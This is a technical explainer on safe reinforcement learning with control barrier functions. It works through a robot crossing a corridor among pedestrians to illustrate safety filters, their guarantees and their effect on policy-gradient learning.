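# Safe reinforcement learning with control barrier functions around people and other agents whose behaviour is uncertain

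## The problem of learning safely around other actors

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts its behaviour to raise the score. Safe reinforcement learning adds a safety requirement, such as that a robot must not hit anyone, which has to be met while the machine still learns. One family of methods from control engineering uses control barrier functions, which are mathematical conditions for screening each action before the machine carries it out. Meeting the safety requirement during learning is hardest when the machine shares its space with people, vehicles or other robots whose behaviour nobody can predict exactly.

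Suppose a delivery robot is learning to cross a corridor where pedestrians walk. The *state* is everything relevant about the situation at one moment, here the position and speed of the robot and each pedestrian. The *action* is the command the robot sends to its wheels. The *dynamics* are the rule that turns the present state and action into the next state. *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a survey by Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), writes this rule as x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)), where x is the state, u the action, w a random disturbance and k the time step. After each step the robot receives a *reward*, perhaps ten points for reaching the far side and a small deduction for every second it takes. Its *policy* is the rule, often a neural network, that it uses to choose an action from what it observes. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward over a run,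 or episode.

That search needs *exploration*, which means trying actions that do not look best on present evidence but may reveal something better. A robot that only repeated its best crossing so far might wait for an empty corridor every time and never learn that it can pass behind a walker. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024) traces the safety problem to this trade-off, in which the learner gives up reward now in the hope of more later and tries some unsafe actions along the way. Some of the usual exploration methods occasionally pick an action at random, and others treat any untried action as promising. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early and influential list of research problems, pointed out that neither approach includes any attempt to avoid dangerous actions, which in a corridor, unlike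 in a video game, can injure someone.

### Why penalties and cost limits leave room for collisions

Subtracting a very large number from the reward for each collision does not by itself make learning safe. A model-free learner learns from the rewards it experiences, without a model of the dynamics, so it has to try a harmful action, or one much like it, before it can learn from the penalty.

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested how well a penalty alone prevents outcomes they defined as catastrophes in three Atari games. In Pong, for example, letting the paddle drift near the bottom of the screen was a catastrophe. A human blocked these outcomes for the first four and a half hours of training. One agent then continued with a penalty but no blocking, and in two of the games the penalty was larger than any score the agent could earn. Its catastrophe rate fell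 to a low level but stayed above zero. In Pong, this was because the network forgot what it had learned about the forbidden zone after a long stretch of good behaviour, and had to re-enter the zone to relearn it. Other agents trained with a classifier that imitated the human and kept blocking catastrophes. They caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the dangers were more varied, deaths fell from 0.005 per frame without oversight to 0.0001.

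Safety penalties are still difficult to use on current robots. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to squat without dropping below a set height. A standard algorithm with a safety penalty of the right weight did about as well as their own constrained method, but that weight varied greatly between tasks, and they saw no clear way to choose it in advance. On a drone that had to dodge moving obstacles, the penalised learner traded safety for a higher return, and larger penalties made its training unstable.

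Much robot learning takes place in simulation, where crashes do no harm, and both of those robots learned this way. Simulation is less of a solution for a robot among people, because the simulator has to include the people. Saunders and colleagues noted that it is hard to simulate how a person would change strategy in response to a machine.

A more principled approach separates harm from reward altogether. A Markov decision process is the standard model of states, actions and rewards, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a cost c for undesirable events and a budget d. The learner then looks for the policy that maximises the expected total reward subject to

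E[ Σ γᵏ c(x(k), u(k)) ] ≤ d,

where E is the average over all the ways a run might go and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later costs less weight. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain the popularity of this formulation by its form: the cost adds up just as the reward does, so the same algorithms can handle both.

The constraint limits only the expected cost, so it can permit rare but severe harm. Suppose that each time step in contact with a pedestrian costs 1, the budget is 0.1 and γ is 1. One policy touches a pedestrian for a single step in one of every ten crossings. Another makes no contact in 99 of every 100 crossings but spends ten steps colliding with a group in the remaining one. Both have an expected cost of exactly 0.1, so both satisfy the constraint. *SHAPO* (2026), a method for safer exploration, treats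 avoiding such rare, very costly runs as a separate objective because a low expected cost does not ensure it. A single budget also allows a low cost at one step to offset an excess at another within the same run. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) prevents this by replacing the budget with a limit at every step.

Many algorithms aim to satisfy the constraint once training has converged, so the policies used during training may violate it. Only one of the online algorithms that Wachi and colleagues list under the expected-cost formulation has a proof of safety during training. Li and Kooij (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, attribute violations to exploration that ignores cost and to biased estimates of future cost. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe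 Exploration* (2026) attributes much of the problem to estimates that are too low. Better estimates reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. In a simulated task where a car has to press buttons among hazards, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, reduced the average cost per episode to 6.01, compared with 9.50 for a learner without constraints.

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) pursue the stricter aim of keeping the robot safe in every training episode, even if it performs badly while it learns. Their algorithm starts with a cautious policy and adds up the cost of the run so far. It switches to the cautious policy when that sum plus a pessimistic forecast of the remaining cost would reach the budget. They prove that, under their assumptions, the constraint holds in every episode with high probability. The guarantee therefore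 covers training, but the constraint in each episode still limits only expected cost, and the analysis requires a budget above zero.

### The safe set and forward invariance

Control engineers usually put the requirement on states instead of on a running total. They choose a function h that is positive where the situation is safe, zero on the border and negative beyond it. The *safe set* is then

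C = { x : h(x) ≥ 0 }.

For the corridor, a first attempt might be h(x) = distance to the nearest pedestrian − 0.5 metres. The set C is *forward invariant* if a system that starts in C never leaves it (if x(0) is in C, then x(t) is in C for all later t). *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) defines safety this way and traces the mathematics to invariance conditions that Nagumo gave in the 1940s. The definition involves no averaging, so leaving C once, in a single run, violates it.

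The first attempt at h fails because it ignores the distance the robot needs to stop. Suppose the robot is 0.6 metres from a stationary person, is closing at 2 metres per second, and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. The state is in C because 0.6 is more than 0.5, but the robot needs 1 metre to stop, so no action will keep it in C. A better choice also subtracts the stopping distance: h(x) = distance − 0.5 − v²/(2a), where v is the closing speed and a is the braking rate. At 2 metres per second, the robot must then start braking 1.5 metres away, which lets it stop 0.5 metres from the person.

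All of this assumed that the person stands still.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Part of the uncertainty lies in the robot's own dynamics. A heavy parcel or a wet floor, for example, lengthens its stopping distance. Brunke and colleagues handle this by splitting f into a part engineers know beforehand and a part the robot must learn from data. The robot can collect this data in an empty hall, and more data generally helps.

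Even a perfect model of the robot's own wheels would not remove the uncertainty about what other actors will do next. A pedestrian may stop to read a message or turn towards a door. Recordings of a thousand pedestrians can show how often people do this, which is useful for setting a margin, but they cannot be used to determine what the person ahead will do in the next half second.

People and other agents also respond to the robot. *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* (Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot and pedestrians who each plan around the other and signal to the other to move aside. It reports that most work on safe robot learning leaves out human interaction, and that most of the work that does include people still ignores this mutual influence. The omission matters more for a robot that is learning than for one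 with a fixed policy. For example, data from a month of timid driving describe how people behave around a timid robot. When training changes the policy, people adapt, and the data no longer describe their behaviour. People who find that the robot always yields may start to walk straight in front of it. An error bound that was accurate when the engineers computed it can therefore become wrong, because the policy that relies on it changes how people behave.

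### What a guarantee covers

Brunke and colleagues observe that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions in the problem statement, so what a proof guarantees depends on which problem statement it uses. Four kinds of problem statement recur in this literature.

| Guarantee | Condition | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case within stated bounds | h(x(k)) ≥ 0 at every step, for every disturbance in a given set | No collision, provided nobody moves faster than 2 metres per second |
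| Over a whole run | P(h(x(k)) ≥ 0 at all steps) ≥ 1 − δ | At least 99 crossings in 100 are free of collisions |
| Per step | P(h(x(k)) ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − ε, for each step separately | At any given moment, the chance of a collision is at most 1% |
| On average | E[total cost] ≤ d | Crossings have at most 0.1 steps of contact on average |

The common labels blur these distinctions. Brunke and colleagues' probabilistic constraint applies to each step separately, and they place limits on expected total cost under "soft" safety, their weakest level. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates soft from hard constraints more simply: a soft constraint limits the number of crashes in a run, and a hard one means that the robot must never crash into a pedestrian. Hard constraints are the natural choice when a single violation is catastrophic, but according to *A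 Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), they require accurate models and a tolerance for overcautious behaviour. The guarantee in the worst-case row is also conditional, and does not apply if somebody runs through the corridor at 4 metres per second.

The per-step row is the easiest to misread. Suppose a crossing takes 80 steps, each with a 99% chance of being safe. If the steps were independent, the chance of a crossing without any violation would be 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%. Whether or not events are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is at most the sum of their chances. This is the union bound, or Boole's inequality. Eighty steps with a 1% risk each add up to 80%, so the bound guarantees only a 20% chance of a safe crossing, and with 100 steps it would guarantee nothing.

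Both figures are correct, and the difference depends on how violations cluster. If no crossing contains more than one violation, violations occur in 80% of crossings and only the guaranteed 20% are safe. If they all fall in the same few crossings, such as those where somebody is looking at a phone, 99% of crossings are safe. A figure of 99% per step is compatible with anything in between. If the 99% holds at every step whatever has happened earlier in the run, the chances multiply and the guaranteed minimum rises to 45%. Guaranteeing 99% for the whole crossing from the union bound alone requires a failure chance of at most 0.0125% per step, which usually requires wider margins and slower crossings.

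By the same inequality, the chance of at least one unsafe step is never more than the expected number of unsafe steps, so a tight enough limit on the expected number can keep most runs safe. With no discounting, a limit of 0.01 expected unsafe steps per crossing implies that at least 99% of crossings are safe. The converse does not hold. A policy that spends fifty steps in the unsafe region in one crossing out of a hundred also keeps 99% of crossings safe, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5. Mestres and colleagues prove a version of this result that allows for discounting, which weakens the guarantee somewhat. In their experiments they trained with the cumulative cost, because directly constraining the probability of a safe run tended to stall learning. Wachi and colleagues likewise report that most earlier work approximates the whole-run constraint or adds assumptions to make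 it tractable.

A control barrier function turns the safe set into an inequality that each action must satisfy. A bound on uncertainty determines how much margin that inequality needs for errors in the robot's model and for the motion of people and other agents. A verifier either proves that a learned policy meets its safety requirement throughout a region of states or returns a state where the proof fails.

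## How a control barrier function corrects unsafe actions

The safe set is a set of states, but the robot chooses actions, so a control barrier function limits which actions are permitted in each state. A small optimisation program then finds the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed.

### The barrier condition

Control engineers mostly work in continuous time, where the model gives the rate at which the state is changing instead of the next state. The standard model is

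ẋ = f(x) + G(x)u.

The dot means rate of change per second, f(x) is the motion that would occur with no action at all, and G(x)u is what the action adds. Engineers call this model *control-affine*, because the action u appears only multiplied by something that depends on the state, never squared or inside another function. By the chain rule, h changes at the rate

ḣ(x, u) = ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·G(x)u,

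where the gradient ∇h(x) lists how steeply h rises with each state variable. In any given state this is a straight-line function of the action, which later makes the optimisation easy.

The *barrier condition* limits how fast h may fall:

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here α is an extended *class-K function*, meaning it is continuous, always increasing, and zero at zero. The simplest choice is α(h) = λh, with a rate constant λ. Deep inside the safe set, h is large, so the condition allows it to fall quickly. The permitted rate of decrease shrinks to zero as the system reaches the border. The function h is a control barrier function (CBF) if, at every safe state, at least one available action satisfies this condition.

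A system that always obeys the condition never leaves the safe set, because on the border α(0) = 0, so h cannot be falling there. By Nagumo's theorem, that is exactly what forward invariance requires. With α(h) = λh there is also a direct proof. The quantity e^(λt)·h changes at the rate e^(λt)(ḣ + λh), which the barrier condition keeps at or above zero. It therefore never drops below its starting value, and so

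h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−λt) ≥ 0.

The margin can shrink towards zero but cannot become negative. The general theorem in Ames and colleagues' 2019 tutorial requires that the gradient of h is not zero anywhere on the border and that the controller's output does not jump between neighbouring states.

Computers act in steps, and the discrete-time condition suits them better:

h(x(k+1)) ≥ κ·h(x(k)), with κ between 0 and 1.

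If κ is 0.9, the margin can shrink by at most a tenth in one step. Applying the inequality k times gives h(x(k)) ≥ κᵏ·h(x(0)), so the margin again never becomes negative. Agrawal and Sreenath used a discrete-time version to navigate a two-legged robot in 2017. In this version, h(x(k+1)) may be a nonlinear function of the action, which can make the closest permitted action harder to find.

With random disturbances, a controller may be able to enforce this inequality only on average, and then the system can leave the safe set. Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound on the chance of that. Suppose that the next h never lands more than b below its expected value and that its variance is at most σ². The chance of leaving the safe set within K steps is then at most

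(s/(r + s))^(r+s)·eʳ, where r = κᴷ·h(x(0))/b and s = Kσ²/b².

For a crossing of 80 steps that starts at h = 1, with b = 0.1 and σ = 0.02, the bound is about 0.02% when κ = 1 and about 11% when κ = 0.99. With κ = 1, however, the robot is never allowed to get closer to the border on average.

### From barrier certificates to the quadratic program

Control barrier functions grew out of a method for checking finished controllers. In the 2000s, researchers verifying hybrid systems, which mix smooth motion with sudden switches, introduced *barrier certificates*. A barrier certificate is a function B that is at most zero at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and never increasing along the system's motion. If one exists, no run from a starting state can reach an unsafe state. The word "barrier" comes from optimisation, where a barrier function is a term added to the objective function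 to keep the solution out of an undesirable region.

A certificate of this kind does not help a controller choose an action. Wieland and Allgöwer addressed this in 2007 by introducing the first control barrier function, which in effect required an action with ḣ ≥ 0 at every safe state. This condition is safe but much too strict. In the corridor, the gap between robot and pedestrian could never shrink, so a robot 20 metres from an approaching pedestrian would have to start backing away.

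Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada relaxed the requirement in 2014, in a conference paper on adaptive cruise control, by allowing the margin to shrink at a limited rate. They used a function such as 1/h, which grows to infinity at the border. The longer paper *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2017) also covers the version with h itself, because infinite values are awkward to handle on a real-time computer. It also proves a converse, that if a closed and bounded safe set is forward invariant, h satisfies the relaxed condition for some α. The relaxation therefore gives the controller more freedom without reducing safety.

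The same two papers put the condition into a *quadratic program*, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. In the cruise-control program, the car should reach the driver's chosen speed and must keep its distance from the car ahead. A slack variable relaxes the speed objective when the two conflict, but the safety constraint has no slack. The 2019 tutorial uses the barrier h = D − τv here, where D is the distance to the car ahead, v is the follower's speed and τ is the minimum time gap in seconds.

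### One control step in the corridor

In robot learning, the policy's proposal takes the place of the speed objective. The resulting *safety filter* solves

minimise ½‖u − u_nom‖² over all available actions u,
subject to ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·G(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)),

where u_nom is the *nominal action*, the one the policy proposed. With a single constraint and no actuator limits, the solution is a short formula. With limits, a standard solver finds it quickly. Ames, Xu and colleagues cite controllers in this form that ran 200 to 1,000 times per second on a human-sized walking robot and on scale-model cars.

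Suppose that the robot and a pedestrian walk straight towards each other in the corridor. The gap between them is g metres and the required gap is 1 metre, so h = g − 1. The robot approaches at speed u, which it can set directly, and the pedestrian approaches at speed w, which it can measure. The gap closes at u + w, so ḣ = −(u + w). With a rate constant of 1 per second, the barrier condition is −(u + w) ≥ −(g − 1), or

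u ≤ g − 1 − w.

When the gap is 4 metres and the pedestrian is walking at 1 metre per second, the policy proposes a speed of 2.5 metres per second. The filter inserts the measured values into the constraint and obtains a speed limit of u ≤ 2. It then sends the wheels the closest permitted speed, 2 metres per second. If the policy had proposed 1.5, the filter would have passed it on unchanged.

If the pedestrian keeps walking and the policy keeps proposing 2.5 metres per second, the margin shrinks from 3 metres to 1.1 metres in one second, and the robot's speed falls to 0.1 metres per second. Just after that, the robot starts to back away. Its backward speed gradually approaches the pedestrian's walking speed, and the gap approaches 1 metre.

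The rate constant sets how early the filter intervenes. At 0.5 per second, the speed limit at a gap of 4 metres would be 0.5 metres per second. At 2 per second, the limit would be 5 metres per second, and the filter would not change the proposed speed of 2.5 metres per second until the gap had shrunk to 2.75 metres. A larger constant gives the policy more freedom but requires sharper corrections later.

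At a gap of 1.5 metres, with the pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second, the limit is −0.9, so the robot must back away at 0.9 metres per second or faster. If it cannot reverse, its lowest speed is 0, no action meets the condition, and the filter is *infeasible*. The gap is still half a metre larger than required, but the pedestrian would close that half metre in 0.36 seconds if the robot stood still. A better-designed filter would not help, because a robot that cannot reverse cannot keep 1 metre away from someone who keeps walking towards it. Any guarantee for such a robot has to assume that the pedestrian stops, or allow a gap of less than 1 metre.

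### Actions that change distance only through speed

Most motors produce force, so the command sets the robot's acceleration and changes its speed only indirectly. Let v be the robot's speed and let u now be its acceleration. The rate of change of h = g − 1 is −(v + w), which does not contain u. In any given state, the barrier condition therefore holds for every action or for none, so the filter cannot enforce it by changing the action. The *relative degree* of h is the number of times one must differentiate it before the action appears, which is 2 here.

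The usual remedy is a *high-order CBF*, which applies the barrier condition twice. It defines ψ = ḣ + λ₁h and requires ψ̇ ≥ −λ₂ψ. If h and ψ both start non-negative, ψ stays non-negative, so ḣ ≥ −λ₁h, which is the original barrier condition. Ames and colleagues describe the version with constant rates, called an exponential CBF, and use it to make a two-legged robot named DURUS walk over stepping stones in simulation. Two position constraints keep the swinging foot inside one circle and outside another, so that it lands on the stone. The barrier can also measure something other than distance. An account from MIT describes engineers using high-order CBFs to keep a soft robot arm from applying excessive force to what it touches.

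In the corridor, with both rate constants at 1 per second and a pedestrian who keeps a steady pace, the high-order condition is

u ≤ (g − 1) − 2(v + w).

Suppose the gap is 4 metres and the robot and pedestrian are moving towards each other at v = 2 and w = 1 metres per second. The filter requires the robot to brake at 3 metres per second squared, so it is infeasible if the motors can manage only 2. Steady braking at 2 metres per second squared would still prevent a collision. The gap would shrink by 2.25 metres over 1.5 seconds, leaving the robot 1.75 metres from the pedestrian and moving backwards at the same pace. The filter excludes this safe action because its rate constants don't reflect the motors' limit.

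### Candidate and valid barriers

A *candidate* CBF is a function that is non-negative at safe states and negative elsewhere. It is *valid* if, at every safe state, some action within the actuator limits satisfies the barrier condition. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee stress this difference in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) because only a valid CBF guarantees that the filter stays feasible at every future step. No general method produces a valid CBF under actuator limits, so engineers often use candidates without this guarantee. Ames, Xu and colleagues had already listed the design of high-order barriers under such limits as an open question.

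A theorem may state that the system stays safe as long as the optimization program has a solution at every step. Readers can easily miss this condition, and the designer may never have shown that it holds. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee point to two published filters for automated vehicles whose guarantees depend on this assumption. When the program has no solution, one of the filters makes an emergency stop, which is not guaranteed to be safe.

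Infeasibility is more likely when several constraints apply at once. The robot in the earlier example, which sets its speed directly, must retreat at 0.9 metres per second from the pedestrian in front. If someone is standing 1.5 metres behind it, the same barrier condition for that person limits the retreat to 0.5 metres per second. No speed satisfies both constraints, although each can be satisfied alone. A humanoid robot in a cluttered room has many such constraints, because every part of each arm could hit something. Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Safety*, developed the Projected Safe Set Algorithm to deal with infeasibility in such cases and tested it in simulation and on a real humanoid. Designers can also add slack to the safety constraints themselves, which always yields an action but gives up the safety guarantee.

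### Sampling, deadlock and wrong models

The continuous-time proof assumes that the controller corrects the action at every instant, but a real controller holds each action until its next update. At a gap of 4 metres, the speed-controlled robot and the pedestrian approach each other at 3 metres per second. With an update every tenth of a second, the margin falls harmlessly from 3 metres to 2.7 before the next correction. If the controller updated only every 1.5 seconds, the two would cover 4.5 metres between corrections and collide. The discrete-time condition prevents this by constraining the state at the next update, but it does not by itself constrain the state between updates. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee therefore limit all their guarantees to the sampling instants of their vehicle model.

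The barrier condition also does not ensure progress. Suppose a pedestrian is standing still in a doorway and the policy always proposes to drive straight ahead. The filter slows the robot to a stop 1 metre from the pedestrian, and the robot stays there. In this *deadlock*, the robot is safe but never completes its task. Two robots that meet in a narrow passage can also block each other. Coarse geometry increases the risk of deadlock. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee observe that many filters for groups of robots treat each one as a disk, and a disk around a long vehicle takes up road space that the vehicle does not need. The filter only selects the safe action closest to the policy's proposal, so the policy, or a planner above it, has to find a detour.

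A wrong model weakens the guarantee more gradually. If the wheels carry the robot up to 0.3 metres per second faster than commanded, the filter ensures only that ḣ ≥ −λh − 0.3. The margin h can become negative, but at h = −0.3/λ the right-hand side is zero and h can fall no further. With a rate constant λ of 1 per second, the robot may come within 0.7 metres of the pedestrian instead of 1. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) shows more generally that a somewhat larger set remains forward invariant when disturbances act on the system. If the error disappears while h is negative, the barrier condition requires h to rise, so the filter steers the robot back towards the safe set, provided the filter is still feasible outside it. To restore the full metre by widening the margin, an engineer has to know how large the error can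 be. An unknown pedestrian speed enters the inequality in the same place as the wheel error.

### Backup policies

One way to obtain a valid barrier is to start from a manoeuvre that the robot can certainly carry out. A *backup policy* is a fixed fallback such as braking or swerving. For each state, imagine that the robot starts the manoeuvre now and carries it through, and let h be the smallest margin that occurs along the way. In symbols, if ρ(x) is the margin that matters, here the gap minus 1, and φ(τ, x) is the state that the manoeuvre reaches after τ seconds, then

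h(x) = the smallest value of ρ(φ(τ, x)) over all τ ≥ 0.

This h is positive only where the manoeuvre works, and it also solves the feasibility problem. A robot already carrying out the manoeuvre follows the trajectory used to calculate h, so the smallest margin still ahead of it cannot shrink. The manoeuvre therefore always satisfies the barrier condition, and the filter always has at least one action to choose from. Ames and colleagues prove this in the tutorial under mild smoothness conditions on the manoeuvre and the margin.

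The stopping-distance term v²/(2a) in the safe set for a stationary person is an example of this construction. For the approaching pedestrian, with the robot braking at up to a = 2 metres per second squared and then backing away, the formula becomes

h = g − 1 − (v + w)²/(2a).

In the state where the high-order filter was infeasible, this h is 3 − 2.25 = 0.75. With a rate constant of 1 per second, the barrier condition requires braking at 1.5 metres per second squared, which the motors can deliver. The calculation assumes that the pedestrian keeps a steady pace and that the robot can reverse at that pace for as long as necessary.

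Few robots allow such a simple formula. A *backup CBF* handles the general case by simulating the manoeuvre at every control step and imposing barrier conditions along the simulated path. The filter must also calculate how a slight change in the present state would shift each point on that path, which requires a lot of computation when there are many state variables. The simulation must end in a set of states already known to be safe, since otherwise a collision could occur just after the simulated path ends. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee's variant, the Backup-Horizon CBF, continues the simulation until every vehicle has stopped.

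Engineers can avoid the optimisation by having the robot switch to the backup policy when needed. Methods such as model predictive shielding check whether the backup policy would still work after the proposed action. If it would, the robot takes the action, and otherwise it switches to the backup policy. This is simpler but more abrupt. In the example, the robot could jump from the proposed acceleration to full braking, whereas the backup CBF would apply 1.5.

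Some designers instead search for a barrier in advance. They assume that h is a polynomial and use *sum-of-squares programming*, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. The tutorial describes such searches for lane keeping and cruise control. These searches require polynomial models, and the safe set they find may be smaller than necessary.

### Reachability and predictive filters

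A backup CBF excludes every state from which its one fallback manoeuvre cannot keep the robot safe. If the fallback is to brake, the filter keeps the robot out of situations where braking would fail but swerving would work. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* removes this restriction by computing, for every state, the best safety margin that any sequence of actions could achieve, usually against the worst disturbance. This gives the largest set of states from which the robot can stay safe.

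The obstacle is the size of the calculation. A grid with 100 values each for the gap, the robot's speed and the pedestrian's speed has a million points. Adding a second pedestrian, with their own gap and speed, raises that to ten billion. Chen's thesis also proposes λ-Reachability, which learns an approximation instead of filling in a grid, and Chen reports more accurate values from less data for a humanoid. But the approximation may be wrong in places, and it lacks the exact solution's guarantee.

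A *predictive safety filter* plans a sequence of actions that ends with the system in a known safe set, carries out the first part of the sequence, and then plans again.

| Method | Computation | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| One-step CBF filter | One small program per step | Depends on the choice of h; a mere candidate may become infeasible |
| Backup CBF | A simulated fallback and a small program per step | Excludes states that only a different manoeuvre could save |
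| Predictive safety filter | A full plan per step | Excludes states with no safe plan within its time horizon |
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | A value for every state, usually in advance; grows exponentially with the number of state variables | The least restrictive |

Engineers can combine a predictive filter with a CBF filter. In *Layered Safety*, Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues (2026) turn a robot's local distance measurements into a map of occupied space and compute a barrier from the map. The predictive filter uses this barrier to plan a safe path from a possibly unsafe command, and the CBF filter then uses the same barrier to correct the action again. The predictive filter plans further ahead than a one-step filter can, but both filters depend on the same measurements, so neither accounts for an obstacle that the sensors miss.

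### Use on humanoid robots

Humanoids combine most of these difficulties. They have many joints, their motor forces change positions only indirectly, and their bodies can collide in several places at once. *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (Morton, Mohnot and Pavone, 2026) presents ConstrainedMimic, a system that enforces constraints in real time on policies trained by reinforcement learning to perform agile whole-body movements. Engineers can add constraints after training, which is useful when a robot moves to a new workplace.

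An October 2026 Novinky.cz article, *Aby neohrožovali lidi. Vědci pohyby robotů hlídají matematikou*, covers research at Caltech, where Ames works, on protecting people who work with or near humanoids. In *CBF-RL*, Ames's group (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) found that a robot can be overcautious when its policy learns without any knowledge of the filter that will later correct it, so they apply the barrier during training instead. Their Unitree G1 humanoid then operated without a filter. With nothing to correct its actions at run time, such a robot's safety depends entirely on how well its policy has learned to respect the barrier.

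## Combining the barrier with reinforcement learning

Engineers can use the barrier in training in four ways. They can filter each action before the robot executes it, make the filter the last layer of the policy network, add the barrier condition to the reward as a penalty, or impose it as a constraint on a planner. The choice determines whether the robot is safe while it explores and what must stay on the robot after training.

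| Place | What the learner receives | Guarantee during exploration | What remains at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on executed actions | The outcome of the corrected action | The filter's own, from the first episode | Usually the filter |
| Differentiable layer in the policy | The same outcome, plus the slope of the correction | The same as for a filter | The layer, as part of the policy |
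| Term in the reward | A penalty for proposals that break the barrier condition | None | The policy alone |
| Constraint in a planner | Predicted outcomes of the permitted plans | Only as good as the model and the barrier | The planner and its constraint |

Designers can also combine a filter with a reward term. CBF-RL, the method behind the humanoid that ran without a filter, uses both, but only during training.

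### The end-to-end method of 2019

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, presented the first algorithm to combine control barrier functions with model-free reinforcement learning. They wrote the dynamics as

x(k+1) = f(x(k)) + G(x(k))u(k) + d(x(k)),

where f and G are an engineer's rough model and d is whatever that model leaves out, such as friction. A *Gaussian process*, a statistical method for learning an unknown function from data, estimates d. For each state it gives a best estimate μ and a standard deviation σ, which is large where the robot has little data. The barrier is linear, h(x) = p·x + q, and the filter requires

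p·(f + Gu + μ) + q − m|p|·σ ≥ κ·h(x).

The left side is a cautious estimate of the next value of h, and a larger m makes it more cautious (m = 2 corresponds to about 95% confidence). As the robot collects data, σ shrinks and the filter permits more actions.

Cheng and colleagues prove that the robot stays in the safe set with the chosen probability, provided the filter always has a solution. If it sometimes has none, a heavily penalised slack variable relaxes the constraint, and the proof covers a somewhat larger set. But the confidence interval holds at one state at a time, so the chosen probability applies to each step, not to a whole run.

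The filter alone left a mismatch. The learning algorithm updates the policy that makes the proposals, while the robot carries out the corrected actions. Cheng and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a compensator, to reproduce the sum of all past corrections, and added its output to the policy's:

u = u_policy + u_compensator + u_filter.

Suppose the first policy proposes 2.5 metres per second in the corridor, where the limit is 2. The filter subtracts 0.5, and the compensator learns to make the same correction in that state. In the next round, the combined proposal starts at 2, so the filter has nothing to correct and the algorithm tries variations around a speed the robot has driven. Errors in the compensator do not affect safety, because the filter still acts last.

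The method was tested in two simulations. In the first, the controller had to balance a pendulum within 1 radian of upright, using a model that overstated the pendulum's mass and length by 40% each. While two standard algorithms, TRPO and DDPG, were learning, they let the pendulum go far outside this range. With the filter, it never left the range under either algorithm. The first policy in training let the pendulum lean to the edge of the range, where the filter held it, but the last policy brought it upright without the filter intervening.

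In the second experiment, the fourth car in a chain of five learned to save fuel while keeping 2 metres from its neighbours. Almost all trials without the filter had collisions, even late in training, while trials with it had none. DDPG never learned to drive well in this task, but with the filter it still caused no collisions. The car received every other car's position, speed and acceleration by radio. The unknown term d depended only on the state, which suits friction better than a driver who brakes for no visible reason.

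### Why a filter flattens the gradient

Many of these algorithms train two networks. The *actor* is the policy. The *critic* estimates the total future reward that follows from an action in a given state. Training changes the actor along the *policy gradient*, the direction that raises this estimate.

Suppose that at a gap of 4 metres the actor proposes 2.5 metres per second and the filter reduces this to 2. The robot drives at 2, but the algorithm records the proposed 2.5 with the resulting reward and next state. An accurate critic trained on many such records gives every proposal above 2 the same value, because the filter reduces them all to 2 and the same reward and next state follow. The critic's slope is therefore zero at 2.5, and the update does not move the actor towards a slower speed, even if 1.2 metres per second would be best because it would let the pedestrian pass first.

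Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. They show that the filter removes the part of the gradient that is perpendicular to the border of the permitted actions. A robot that can also sidestep would still learn which sideways speed is best. Where two constraints meet in a corner, more of the gradient disappears. When a filter switches to a fixed fallback, the whole gradient disappears, because the executed action no longer depends on the policy. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) therefore replaces the switch with a gradual transition.

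The same problem arises if the filter is a layer of the policy. In the corridor the filter computes min(u, 2), whose derivative is 1 below the limit and 0 above it. The chain rule multiplies the gradient by this derivative, so the gradient is exactly zero above the limit. With the filter outside the policy, the gradient there depends on the critic, and an imperfect critic may smooth over the kink at the limit and give a nonzero gradient. Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing did more harm to the layer version, although with suitable remedies it matched or beat the version with the filter outside. They prove that the two versions make identical updates for one class of algorithms, which use stochastic policies and a critic that estimates only state values.

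None of this lowers the best achievable performance. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both versions have the same optimal value, and *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training behind a filter need not prevent the learner from reaching an optimal constrained policy. But a finite training run may never get near that optimum. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 4 of 10 runs behind a filter stalled from the start, which the paper attributes to a critic that had become flat across much of the action range.

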